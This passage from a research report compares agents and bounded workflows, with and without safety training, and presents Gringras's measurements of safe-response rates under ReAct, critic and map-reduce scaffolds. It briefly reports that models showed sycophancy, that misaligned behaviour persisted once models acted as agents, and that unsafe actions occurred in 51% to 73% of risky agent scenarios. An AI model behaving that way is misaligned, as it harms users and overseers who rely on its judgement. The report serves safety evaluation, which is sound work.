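| Alignment tax | 3 points | 2 points | |

Each cell answers a different question:

- **Agent without safety training:** how much the model can do, and how much harm it causes with neither protection.
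- **Workflow without safety training:** whether limits alone can contain a model that nobody has tried to align.
- **Agent with safety training:** whether good behaviour learned in training survives when the model acts for itself.
- **Workflow with safety training:** whether limits still add anything once the model has had safety training.

Comparing an untrained research agent with a commercial model in a workflow gives a gap of 78 − 60 = 18 points, which combines both costs. The full table gives each cost separately. The difference between the two architectural costs in the table measures how much architecture and training interact. Here it is 1 point, so the costs are almost additive.

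The incident counts matter more for deciding which measures to adopt. In 10,000 runs, safety training alone prevents 16 of the agent's incidents but leaves 300 more bugs unfixed, or about 19 per incident prevented. Moving the trained model into the workflow prevents 3 more incidents and leaves another 1,500 bugs unfixed, or 500 per incident prevented. If safety training did not carry over and the trained agent still caused 18 incidents, the workflow would prevent 17 of them, leaving about 88 more bugs unfixed per incident prevented.

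MacDiarmid and colleagues, cited in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), found that safety training based on human feedback failed to prevent misaligned behaviour when models moved from chat to agent settings.

The experiment would be practical with open models. Huang and colleagues started from public reasoning models and published their safety data, so others could repeat the training and run all four cells. By the same statistical standards as before, detecting a 10-point interaction would take about 650 independent runs per cell, and detecting a 3-point interaction would take about 7,300. Researchers would also need to give both versions equal practice in both designs, or scaffold-specific training would distort the result again.

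### Measured safety under different scaffolds

Gringras comes closest to filling the bottom row, but he measured safety, not lost performance. He ran six commercial and open models on 2,617 test items in four configurations, a total of 62,808 runs. He analysed 60,112 of them after excluding faulty records, such as 2,000 that came from the wrong Gemini model. The items tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them) and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

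| Configuration | Safe responses | Change from single call |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 75.9% | |
| ReAct loop | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Model with a critic that reviews its answer | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

The ReAct loop and the critic made practically no difference, since both changes fell within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

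Map-reduce, a fixed workflow that splits a question into parts, answers each separately and combines the answers, was the clearest example of a bounded workflow in the study and had the worst safety score. Much of the drop in its score may come from how safety was measured, because the splitting step usually removed the multiple-choice options before the model answered the parts. In a separate test, changing only the question format and its matching scoring method moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points.

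The averages also hide opposite effects. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on the sycophancy items, while Llama 4 gained 18.8. Gringras had used Opus to build much of the test software, which could have subtly favoured that model, but excluding Opus still left a 5.6-point drop under map-reduce. He recommends that firms test every combination of model and scaffold they intend to use.

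The small ReAct effect is weaker evidence that autonomy is safe. The loop had only a calculator, a text search and a notepad, and about three-quarters of the ReAct records that include tool-call data show no tool call. None of these tools could delete a file or enter someone else's system, so the study provides little evidence about the harm that bounded designs are meant to prevent. Gringras cites work in more realistic agent settings where unsafe behaviour appeared in 51% to 73% of risky scenarios, but there is no matching figure for the same models in a bounded design.
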